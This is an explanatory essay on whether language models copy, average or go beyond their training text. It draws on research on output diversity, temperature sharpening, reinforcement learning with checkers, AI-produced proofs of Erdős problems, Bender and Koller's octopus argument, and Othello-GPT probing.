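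A chatbot has the model but not the compressed bits needed to recover a particular text. Decoding random bits with the model would produce a random sample from its probabilities, which is what a sampling decoder produces. Chiang is right that much of the original is gone. Training keeps the fact that "Canberra" appears 70% of the time in pages on this subject, but usually loses which page said what. When the model writes, it fills in the missing detail with a definite choice made at random rather than an average.

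Chiang also claims that no one can ever get an exact match from such a file, because it doesn't store the words. This is true of most text, but the extraction of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 shows that it is false for some books. The model differs in this way from an ordinary blurry photograph, which is blurred all over.

Chiang would drop the comparison if models started to produce text as good as the text they learned from. His practical test is whether companies are willing to train new models on that output. Researchers have already trained small models on GPT-4's output in the TinyStories collection, but that shows only that the output is good enough for simple stories. Post-training that rewards a model for answers a program has checked is stronger evidence against the comparison. A photocopy of a photocopy loses detail that nothing restores, whereas a program that accepts only correct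 answers adds information about which answers are correct. By Chiang's test, the comparison is weakest for mathematics and code, where such checks are easiest.

Arithmetic was also one of Chiang's main examples. He notes that the best way to compress a million sums would be to write a calculator program, and that GPT-3 hadn't done so, since it got only about 10% of sums with five-digit numbers right. That evidence is about a model from 2020. Even then, Chiang says, most of its correct answers to shorter sums weren't anywhere on the web, whereas a JPEG can't show things that weren't in the picture.

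### A weighted sum of training examples

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) makes the most ambitious mathematical claim of this kind. A kernel machine is an older type of program that stores its training examples. It compares a new input with each stored example and adds up the examples' contributions, weighted by similarity. If a neural network is approximately a kernel machine, its output is approximately a weighted sum of contributions from its training examples.

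The main idea of the proof is simple bookkeeping. At each step of gradient descent, every example nudges the weights a little, and each nudge slightly changes the output for every possible input. The final output for an input x is therefore the untrained network's output plus the sum of all these changes. Grouping the changes by the example that caused them gives

y(x) = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

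Here b is the untrained network's output for x, and aᵢ reflects how far the network's output for xᵢ was from its target during training. K, the path kernel, is large if, during training, small changes to the weights affected the outputs for x and xᵢ in similar ways.

Suppose a model with a single weight w computes y = wx. It starts at w = 0 and learns from two examples, one with input 1 and answer 2, the other with input 2 and answer 4. Training with squared error brings w to 2. The first example contributes 0.4 of this and the second contributes 1.6, because the second has both a larger error and a larger effect on the weight. For an input of 10, the model outputs 20, of which 4 comes from the first example and 16 from the second. The output is therefore a sum of contributions from the two examples, but it isn't an average of their answers, since any average of 2 and 4 lies between them.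 The weights in an average have to be positive and add up to 1, and the theorem doesn't require either condition.

In a language model, the sum applies to the scores that go into the softmax step, and many of the contributions are negative. An example in which "Sydney" comes next raises the score of "Sydney" and lowers the score of "Canberra". Softmax then exponentiates the totals, so contributions that add in the scores multiply in the probabilities, whereas in a mixture the probabilities themselves add. If two examples each add 1 to a token's score and leave a rival's unchanged, the odds of that token against the rival rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

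The theorem requires the model's output to vary smoothly with its weights and the steps of gradient descent to be infinitely small. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) extends it to steps of ordinary size, with an error that depends on the sum of the squared step sizes. Domingos shows that the theorem also covers training on random batches, but leaves other variants of gradient descent as an open problem. Developers commonly train language models with such variants, so the original theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models.

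Researchers also disagree about what the theorem means. Domingos takes it to show that deep networks essentially memorize their data and compare new inputs with it, and he doubts that they discover new ways of representing the data. But in an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients aᵢ are fixed once training ends, whereas in the theorem they depend on the new input. Domingos mentions this in a remark, and Courtois and colleagues find the dependence hard to interpret. If the coefficients can change freely with the input, almost any function can be written as a weighted sum of examples, so the theorem's content comes from its particular kernel. That kernel depends on the path the weights took in training, and two inputs can be similar by this measure even if they look nothing alike. Domingos gives the example of a wave's peaks, which can be any distance apart and still count as similar.

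Courtois and colleagues agree with him on the practical point. In their 2022 experiments with small image networks, the kernel helped to explain the predictions on simple tasks. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on shapes too different from those in training, as one would expect of a program that works by comparison with examples. These results don't necessarily apply to language models.

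The theorem also applies to any model trained in this way, whether it has memorized its data or learned the rule behind them, so it doesn't count against language models in particular. For example, the one-weight model is a weighted sum of its two examples, and it still doubles every number correctly.

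## Whether the output is typical of its sources or goes beyond them

A model that had perfectly learned the mix of habits in its training text would be as varied as the people who wrote it, and right as often as they are. Chatbots differ in two ways that seem hard to reconcile. They tend to give many users much the same answer to an open question, and on some tasks a model can outperform everyone whose text it learned from. Sharpening, which is any change that moves probability towards the answers that were already most likely, partly explains both.

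### Three questions at a lower temperature

The simplest way to sharpen a distribution is to lower the temperature. A temperature of 0.5, for instance, squares the probabilities and then rescales them. Whether this helps depends on the question.

| Question | The writers' answers | The model's answers at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | right 60%, four wrong answers 10% each | right 90%, wrong 2.5% each |
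| Shared misconception | wrong 55%, right 45% | wrong 60%, right 40% |
| Five good answers | 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% | 40, 28, 18, 10 and 4% |

For the first question, the right answer's probability becomes 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 0.9. The model does better than the writers, with no better information, because the writers who are wrong are split among different mistakes. This works even when the right answer has no majority. If 30% of the writers know it and the rest split evenly over seven mistakes, squaring raises its probability to 56%.

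When most writers share a misconception, the same arithmetic makes the model worse than they are, and at temperature zero it is wrong every time. The third question has no errors to remove, so the only effect is that the commonest answer crowds out the others. (The table treats each answer as a single token. In longer answers the decoder sharpens one token at a time, and the result can differ, as it did when greedy decoding missed the most probable answer about Australia.)

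### How alike the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models' answers vary when a request has many good answers. The researchers took 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations, collected 50 responses to each from every model at a temperature of 1, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They used another network to turn each response into a vector, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common.

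When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both advertised phone cases with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models, both from Alibaba, wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share data sources or train on other models' output, but the companies don't disclose enough for anyone to tell.

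A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Responses to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but that is a weak baseline, because two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a phone advertisement. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared responses that answer the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

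The best evidence of sameness on a single topic comes from this critique. Jiang and colleagues had described the models' metaphors about time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 750 metaphors about time, and used another language model to label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some responses gave several metaphors, but among the 617 that gave only one, 85.1% compared time to a river.

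The effective number summarizes the spread as the number of equally common options that would have the same entropy. In the example of the five good answers, sharpening lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0. For the models' single metaphors about time, it was only 1.86. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and changing the prompt could reliably increase the variety.

Neither study gave people the same metaphor-writing task. "Time is a river" is an old comparison, and people might also choose it more often than any other. It would be surprising if 85% of them did, but nobody has shown that the models' metaphors are less varied than those in their training text.

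When the correct distribution is known, a model's output can be judged without a human comparison. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should be equally likely. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap between the top two options' scores was more than 14, which means odds of more than e¹⁴ to 1, or about 1.2 million to 1. Doubling the temperature to 2 halves a gap of 14 to 7, but the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. The paper traces the collapse to post-training on instructions, though pretraining could also explain some preference for one option, because people are bad at choosing at random too.

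### Why post-training narrows the range

Preference alignment can make a model's output less varied even when the temperature stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of this loss to "typicality bias", human raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. Mathematically, this bias has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

Developers want the model to produce responses that raters like, but they usually also penalize it for moving far from where it started. If r is a response's rating and β is the strength of this penalty, the best compromise multiplies each response's old probability p by a factor that depends on its rating:

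new p ∝ p × e^(r/β)

(The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.) Suppose that several responses are equally good, but raters give a bonus of α × ln p to the more familiar ones. The factor is then e^(α ln p/β), which equals p^(α/β), so

new p ∝ p^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, the same as at a temperature of 0.5. A chatbot running at a temperature of 1 would then choose among good answers as its pretrained version did at 0.5. Real raters may not follow this formula, but any consistent preference for the familiar also makes the chatbot favor familiar answers more than its pretrained version did.

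If this account is right, the rarer answers are still in the model, and a different request may bring them out. In a technique called verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers, for example five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, and then draws one from the list. The model now has to produce a plausible list of jokes instead of one likely joke, and a plausible list contains different jokes. The technique also fits the finding that models can describe distributions they can't sample from. But raters' tastes are unlikely to be the only cause of sameness, because they don't explain why models from different companies share whole phrases unless the raters or the training data also have a lot in common.

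### Beating the players who supplied the games

Sharpening can also take a model beyond its sources. The best-known demonstration used chess, where ratings measure skill on a single scale. *Transcendence* (2024) describes small transformers trained to predict the next move in games between amateurs on the website Lichess. One model saw only players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two played at roughly 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1, this advantage disappeared.

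The first row of the table gives the reason. Weak players often find a sensible move and sometimes blunder, but different players blunder in different positions and in different ways. The sensible move is therefore often the most common one in any given position, and a model that always plays the most common move avoids most of the blunders. Letting the players vote before each move would have much the same effect.

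The explanation also predicts that the method should fail when most weak players fall for the same trap, because the sharpened model will then fall for it every time. The third model did not surpass its 1500-rated players, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in its data. *Transcendence* claims only that low temperatures remove errors from what the players already knew, and presents no evidence that they lead to new abstract reasoning. A move that hardly any of the players would consider stays improbable at every temperature.

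So the model outperforms each of its sources without going beyond what they collectively know. Choosing the most common move among a thousand mediocre players at each turn can produce play that is much better than mediocre. This counts against the usual dismissive version of the averaging description, which assumes that a blend of mediocre writers must be mediocre.

A 2025 follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, calls this effect skill denoising and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalization. Skill selection needs no sharpening. Suppose a chemist answers 90% of chemistry questions and 50% of legal questions correctly, a lawyer has the reverse record, and each writes only about their own subject. Both would score 70% on a test with equal numbers of each kind of question. A model that has only learned to write like whoever usually writes on each subject would score 90%.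 In skill generalization, the model gives answers that no single source could have given, for instance when one writer supplied half of the necessary facts and another supplied the rest.

### Rewards from a checker

All of these methods work with what the writers wrote, while reinforcement learning on checked answers adds information from outside that text. The model writes a batch of solutions to a math or coding problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one or runs the code against tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful solutions more likely and those in failed ones less likely. This repeats over many thousands of problems. Nobody needs to have written a solution, as long as a program can recognize a correct result.

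The formula for preference alignment applies here too, with a rating of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take a question to which most writers give the wrong answer, and let β be 0.2, so that each correct answer's probability grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, before rescaling:

| Answer | After pretraining | At T = 0.5 | After rewards from a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common mistake | 70% | 88% | 8% |
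| Rarer mistake | 25% | 11% | 3% |
| Right answer | 5% | under 1% | 89% |

A lower temperature nearly eliminates the right answer, whereas training with the checker makes it the usual one. This training moves probability towards the answer that was least likely before training, so it isn't sharpening as defined above. Once the right answer is the most likely, further training does sharpen the distribution. The 89% isn't an estimate of how often people write that answer, so the averaging description fits only the model's starting point.

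Describing the output as a copy also becomes less accurate, because the model now learns from solutions it wrote itself. Those solutions may contain familiar phrases and methods, but they needn't appear anywhere in the training text, and a checker rewards them for working, not for resembling existing text.

The multiplication cannot raise a probability of zero. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but training can only reward solutions that appear in the batch. If the right solution has a probability of one in a million and the model makes 64 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is about one in 16,000. This limit is central to a dispute over what reinforcement learning achieves.

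### New abilities or better odds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared models before and after this kind of training, giving them many attempts at each problem. The measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

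Suppose the original model, usually called the base model, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 60% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5% of the problems on average and the trained model 30%. With 14 attempts, the base model is slightly ahead, at 51% to 50%. With 100, it almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first. Training has made the model far more reliable but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

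Across several model families and tasks in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems when k was small, and the base models solved more when k was large. An analysis of the solutions indicated that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. The study concludes that reasoning ability comes from the base model and is limited by it. But distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, could add new patterns of reasoning.

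Making many attempts also raises the chance of a lucky success. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once in a thousand attempts. A correct answer then shows little unless somebody reads the working. Code is much less likely to pass a set of tests by accident, so this objection applies less to the coding results.

Saying that a solution is "already" in the base model is meaningful only if we specify a number of attempts that someone could actually make. Softmax gives every possible text some probability, so in the loosest sense even an untrained network contains every proof. A few hundred attempts is a reasonable standard, and by that standard the 2025 result is informative. But the result is about particular training runs and doesn't establish a limit on the method.

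Later work challenges the conclusion on those grounds. *ProRL*, an Nvidia study from 2025, trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones.

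A curriculum that starts with easier problems could help a model solve long problems that are practically out of its reach, even though it can sometimes do each step. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right a quarter of the time, its chance of a complete solution is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, so training directly on that problem would almost never produce a success to reward. Easier problems that need only one or two of the steps will often produce one. If practice on those raises the chance of each step to 80%, the chance of solving the long problem becomes 0.8¹⁰, or about one in nine.

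Whether to call that a new ability depends partly on whether "ability" refers to individual steps or whole problems. The model only became more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now solve problems it couldn't solve before. The many-attempts test does settle the narrower question of whether a given training run made some solutions harder to reach, as the runs in the 2025 study often did.

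### New uses for familiar objects

Outperforming one's sources on known kinds of problem is different from producing something new. In an experiment published in 2023, the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik tried to separate the two. They described a task, such as drawing a circle without a compass, and offered three objects: a ruler, a teapot with a round base, and a stove. The ruler goes with compasses in most people's minds and in most text, but only the teapot helps, because one can trace around its base.

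Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 95%. GPT-4, the best of the models, chose it about 75% of the time. The models came much closer to people when asked which object goes best with a compass. The psychologists took these results as support for their view that language models are a technology for passing on what people already know.

The result fitted the models of its time well, since a system that follows associations in text should pick the ruler. Even then, GPT-4 picked the teapot far more often than it would have by following the association or guessing among three objects. The experiment is weak evidence about current models, which were trained differently and whose training text may include the teapot problem. A fairer test of novelty would use questions that nobody had answered when the models were trained.

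### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics meet that condition, but a claim of novelty still needs checking. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature, a useful search that people had mistaken for discovery.

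Bloom later helped build a test that avoids this mistake. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the test's 68 conjectures, all of which were open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures he judged difficult and interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A separate program, Comparator, accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly the stated conjecture and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms.

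The research organization Epoch AI ran five models, with one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Astra resolved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Its 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures all failed. The extra attempts don't count towards the benchmark score, but Comparator checked their proofs in the same way.

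One of the five was a question that Erdős first asked in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best construction known before, the largest member was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any fixed fraction, some large enough set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

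The typical view in the training text can't explain this result, since the proof refutes the conjecture. Astra also refuted a conjecture in problem 74, about how many colours certain infinite networks need. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such networks could need infinitely many, even under very strict conditions, but Astra proved that three always suffice if the conditions are strict enough. It proved this in all six attempts, and on a first reading Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among them, which one wouldn't expect from a single memorized text.

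Even so, the ideas were not necessarily new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas and techniques, and that a small change everybody had missed may solve even a famous problem. They describe many of the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems as straightforward modifications of well-known techniques for questions people had forgotten. They regard a few others as a turning point, including the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. According to *Quanta Magazine*, one AI solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days people used related techniques to solve other important problems.

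On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a far larger collection, 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, from an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model's success rate was about 9% before any corrections. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated one argument and two papers that relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

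It is less clear how much of the collection others have verified. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third came with formal proofs, perhaps because of a different counting method. For the rest, readers depend on experts to check the text. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

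A Lean proof removes most doubt about the logic, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. This is a real concern with OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

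The strongest independent evidence therefore comes from problems whose formal statements outsiders fixed in advance. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by OpenAI's October release. The weakest evidence is OpenAI's claim on 26 October to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics. Outsiders could not check the 1,147-page proof because the company gave it to a committee of five physicists and did not publish it.

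How the model arrived at the October proofs is also uncertain. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results. Even if the model had more help than OpenAI said, a checked proof would still be valid.

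### What "recombination" still rules out

People who think the output is copied can accept all of these proofs and still call them recombinations of what mathematicians had already written. Whether they are right depends on the size and kind of the pieces being recombined.

The claim that a model's output is recombined pieces of its training text is trivially true if single tokens count as pieces. If the pieces are passages, a search of the training text could test it. A model's proof of an open conjecture may quote standard definitions and lemmas word for word, but the complete proof can't be in the training text if nobody had found one. To support the claim, someone would have to show that the rest of the proof consists of long passages from other texts, and that these fit an argument their authors weren't making.

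More often, the claim is that models recombine existing ideas and techniques. This is plausible for many of the AI proofs, perhaps most, but it is equally plausible for most human proofs. A critic who uses it to deny that models produce anything new has to deny the same of a mathematician who solves an old problem with a method from another field. The claim would still exclude a concept or technique that nobody could trace to earlier ones, but it isn't clear how many of those have ever existed.

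The recombination also can't be haphazard. With 1,000 known techniques and a proof that uses ten of them in order, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, almost all of them useless. Astra could run Lean on its drafts and try again, which helped it reject bad sequences, but no computer could test more than a negligible fraction of 10³⁰. The model had to propose promising sequences far more often than chance would, which the 2021 phrase "haphazardly stitching together" leaves out.

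A benchmark measures only whether a model can solve the problems it receives, so it doesn't test whether the description fits the model's choice of questions. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder than answering it. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of the October problems itself, because they are so specific or so contrary to expert opinion that nobody at the company is likely to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked whether the model had done so.

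## Whether a model that predicts text can know anything

Someone could accept that GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture of Erdős and still deny that it knows any mathematics. The best-known argument for this position starts from the fact that a language model learns from words alone, and concludes that no learner, however clever, could work out from words alone what they are about. The argument doesn't depend on the model copying or averaging its training text. Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller published it in 2020 in *Climbing towards NLU*, a year before the stochastic parrots paper relied on it.

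### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at spotting patterns and in time can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

Small talk goes well. Then A describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts and asks B to build one and report back. The octopus can send a compliment like the ones B used to send, but it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. Later a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

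Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs, each of which matches an expression (E) with a communicative intention (I), and the intention has to be about something outside language. The argument has three steps:

1. To understand language is to connect expressions with something outside language.
2. Training gives a language model only expressions, which Bender and Koller call form.
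3. Form alone doesn't show which expressions go with which things, so the model can't learn the connection.

The connection they have in mind includes more than intentions. In a 2025 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender separates an expression's standing meaning, which anyone who speaks the language can work out, from what a speaker is using it to do. If a man wonders aloud whether to take his umbrella, asks if it's raining and hears "yes", the standing meaning of the answer is that it's raining. The speaker may also be giving him advice about the umbrella. Bender and Koller deny that a text-only model learns even the standing meaning, since that too has to connect with rain.

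Bender still holds this view. In the El País interview *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she describes language models as systems that only manipulate form. The claim covers every possible learner, so if it is right, a bigger network or more text of the same kind can't help.

### What text gives away

The third step is the most doubtful, because a text can contain information that none of its sentences state. Suppose letters about an unfamiliar town give three straight-line distances: 3 kilometres from the mill to the harbour, 4 from the mill to the church, and 5 from the harbour to the church. Since 3² + 4² = 5², the lines from the mill to the other two places form a right angle, although nobody wrote that down. With enough distances, a reader could map the town.

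The drawing might still be a mirror image of the real town, and the distances don't show which way is north. A sentence that puts the church east of the mill would help only a reader who can already connect "east" with a direction. So the text supplies the town's structure but not how that structure matches real places and directions. Learning the real locations of a few landmarks from outside the text would be enough to match all of it. How far the octopus argument succeeds therefore depends on how much of understanding is knowing the structure, as opposed to connecting it to the world.

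Lupyan et al. (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that a sufficiently powerful learner exposed to language acquires a compressed model of the world, including many of the concepts and causal relations that human thought depends on.

One of Bender's own examples suggests why prediction might push a network in this direction. In "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" most likely means the police. With "advocated" in place of "feared", it most likely means the protestors. A translator into French has to decide which group is meant, because the pronoun for the police is "elle". Bender thinks surface patterns can approximate the answer, but that the general case requires understanding the text and society. Pretraining penalizes a network for every such pronoun it predicts badly, so it rewards whatever solves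 the general case, though this doesn't guarantee that any network will learn to solve it.

In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, the blogger SE Gyges disputes nearly every step of the octopus argument, partly by citing a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues. The study found that as networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images improve, they represent things in ways that are more alike. This would be surprising if text contained only surface patterns. However, the match was far from complete, at about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. The two kinds of network could also represent things similarly without either one's representations being connected to the things themselves.

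Gyges also points out that text-only models can now explain how to build a catapult. This isn't quite the test in the story, because the web has many descriptions of catapults and the cable carried none. A better example is an early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained on text alone, which worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It put the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and laid the laptop on top of them.

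Bender and Koller used the octopus's bad advice as evidence that it didn't understand, and they reported that GPT-2 gave useless replies to a plea about a bear and some sticks. A defender of the octopus argument could dismiss good advice as only words, but would then have to give up bad advice as evidence against understanding.

### Meaning without pointing

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill questioned the first step in 2022. They argued that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, so a model that captures those relations has captured part of the meaning, even without any link to objects. Someone who can say that eleven is odd, prime and one more than ten has a fair grasp of the number, even though nobody can point at it. Gyges's examples are group theory and habeas corpus, which hardly anybody learns by sight or touch.

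The reply is stronger for some words than for others. Trott observes in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* that his sense of the word "cat" draws on the cats he has met, and that most current theories of word meaning include both patterns of use and experience. On such a theory, a model trained only on text could have most of the meaning of "habeas corpus" but less of the meaning of "cat".

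Gyges calls the octopus argument circular because its conclusion, that language doesn't contain meaning, follows from defining meaning as something outside language. That's a little harsh, since the conclusion of any valid argument follows from its premises, and Bender defends her definition with research on how people communicate. But Gyges is right that readers who hold a different theory of meaning have no reason to accept the conclusion.

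In another reply, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cited Helen Keller to argue that no particular sense is necessary for forming concepts. Bender objects that he can't show that language models have the inner lives and relationships of people, and that the comparison demeans Deafblind people. His point about concepts was narrower than that. But Keller had touch, smell and a body that moved through the world, so her case shows only that people can form concepts without sight and hearing. It leaves open whether a learner with no senses could form them.

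### Pictures, tests and tools

The second step, that training supplies only form, was roughly true of GPT-3. Gyges argues that it has been false of every leading model since GPT-4, because developers train these models on images as well as text and reward them for code that runs and proofs that pass verification.

In 2020, Bender and Koller accepted that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training adds "grounding data of some kind", to the extent that the data represents that meaning. In their example, a learner that sees only code in the programming language Java has no information about what the code does when it runs. But some code comes with unit tests, short checks that pair a call with its expected result, such as "add(2, 3) should give 5", and Bender and Koller allowed that these provide partial grounding. Reinforcement learning on checked answers supplies millions of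 such pairs.

By their own standard, then, a model trained on captioned photographs could have a limited understanding. It could connect "coconut" with how coconuts look, but not with their weight or taste, or with what A wanted to do with them. In a 2022 survey that Moore reports, 51% of language researchers thought language models understand language, and 67% thought so of models that also process other input, such as images.

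Training on pictures doesn't guarantee that a particular answer depends on a picture. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports a Stanford study that gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, six standard tests of image understanding with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. On 200 separate questions about images that didn't exist, all the models tested described visual details in more than 60% of cases.

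Much of this is a fault in the tests, whose wording evidently reveals many of the answers, and the images accounted for the rest of the accuracy. Still, a high score on such a test is poor evidence of grounding. Even a model that makes full use of its pictures has never handled anything in them. For that reason, *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) treats these models as an ideal test of how much the pairing of words and images can teach. Tools offer another route to grounding. Trott describes a 2022 Google system that connected a language model to a physics simulator and became better at questions about the physical world.

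### Three senses of "know"

The octopus argument is about understanding language. Whether a model knows a fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, depends on which of several meanings of "know" we use.

| Sense | What it takes | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable truth | True answers, however someone words the question | Tests with varied and related questions |
| A tracking state | Something inside that corresponds to the fact and drives the answer | Experiments that change the inside and watch the output |
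| Justified belief | Taking the fact to be true, for good reasons | Consistency, the real causes of the answer, and a theory of justification |

An atlas gives reliable answers but has no internal process that produces them. A thermometer has an internal state that tracks the temperature and determines the reading, but few people would say it has beliefs. So a model could easily know things in one sense and not in another.

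Current models answer many questions reliably, but a model that answers a question correctly may fail when the question is reversed. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. A person who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can usually say who her son is.

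Bender and Inie write that even flawless performance of a task doesn't make a system intelligent. In her encyclopedia article, Bender adds that claims about a model's abilities are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces better-than-chance answers. It's reasonable to ask for such a theory, and researchers who study the inside of networks have begun to develop one.

### Changing a representation

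Researchers' basic method is to look for a pattern in the network's internal vectors that corresponds to some fact, change the pattern while the network is running, and check whether the output changes as it should if the network were using that pattern. Changing the pattern is essential because a network can contain information that it never uses. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple formula could predict a place's latitude and longitude fairly well from the vectors that Llama 2 models computed for its name. This finding shows that the vectors contain the information, but it doesn't by itself show that the models use it.

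The classic demonstration is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues built in 2022. Othello is a board game in which each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", without showing it a board or any rules. It learned to suggest legal moves almost without error. It still did so when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, so it can't simply have memorized games.

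They then trained a second network to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's vectors. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained model's vectors. Finally, they altered Othello-GPT's vectors until the second network read a square as black instead of white. Othello-GPT's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could have produced that board.

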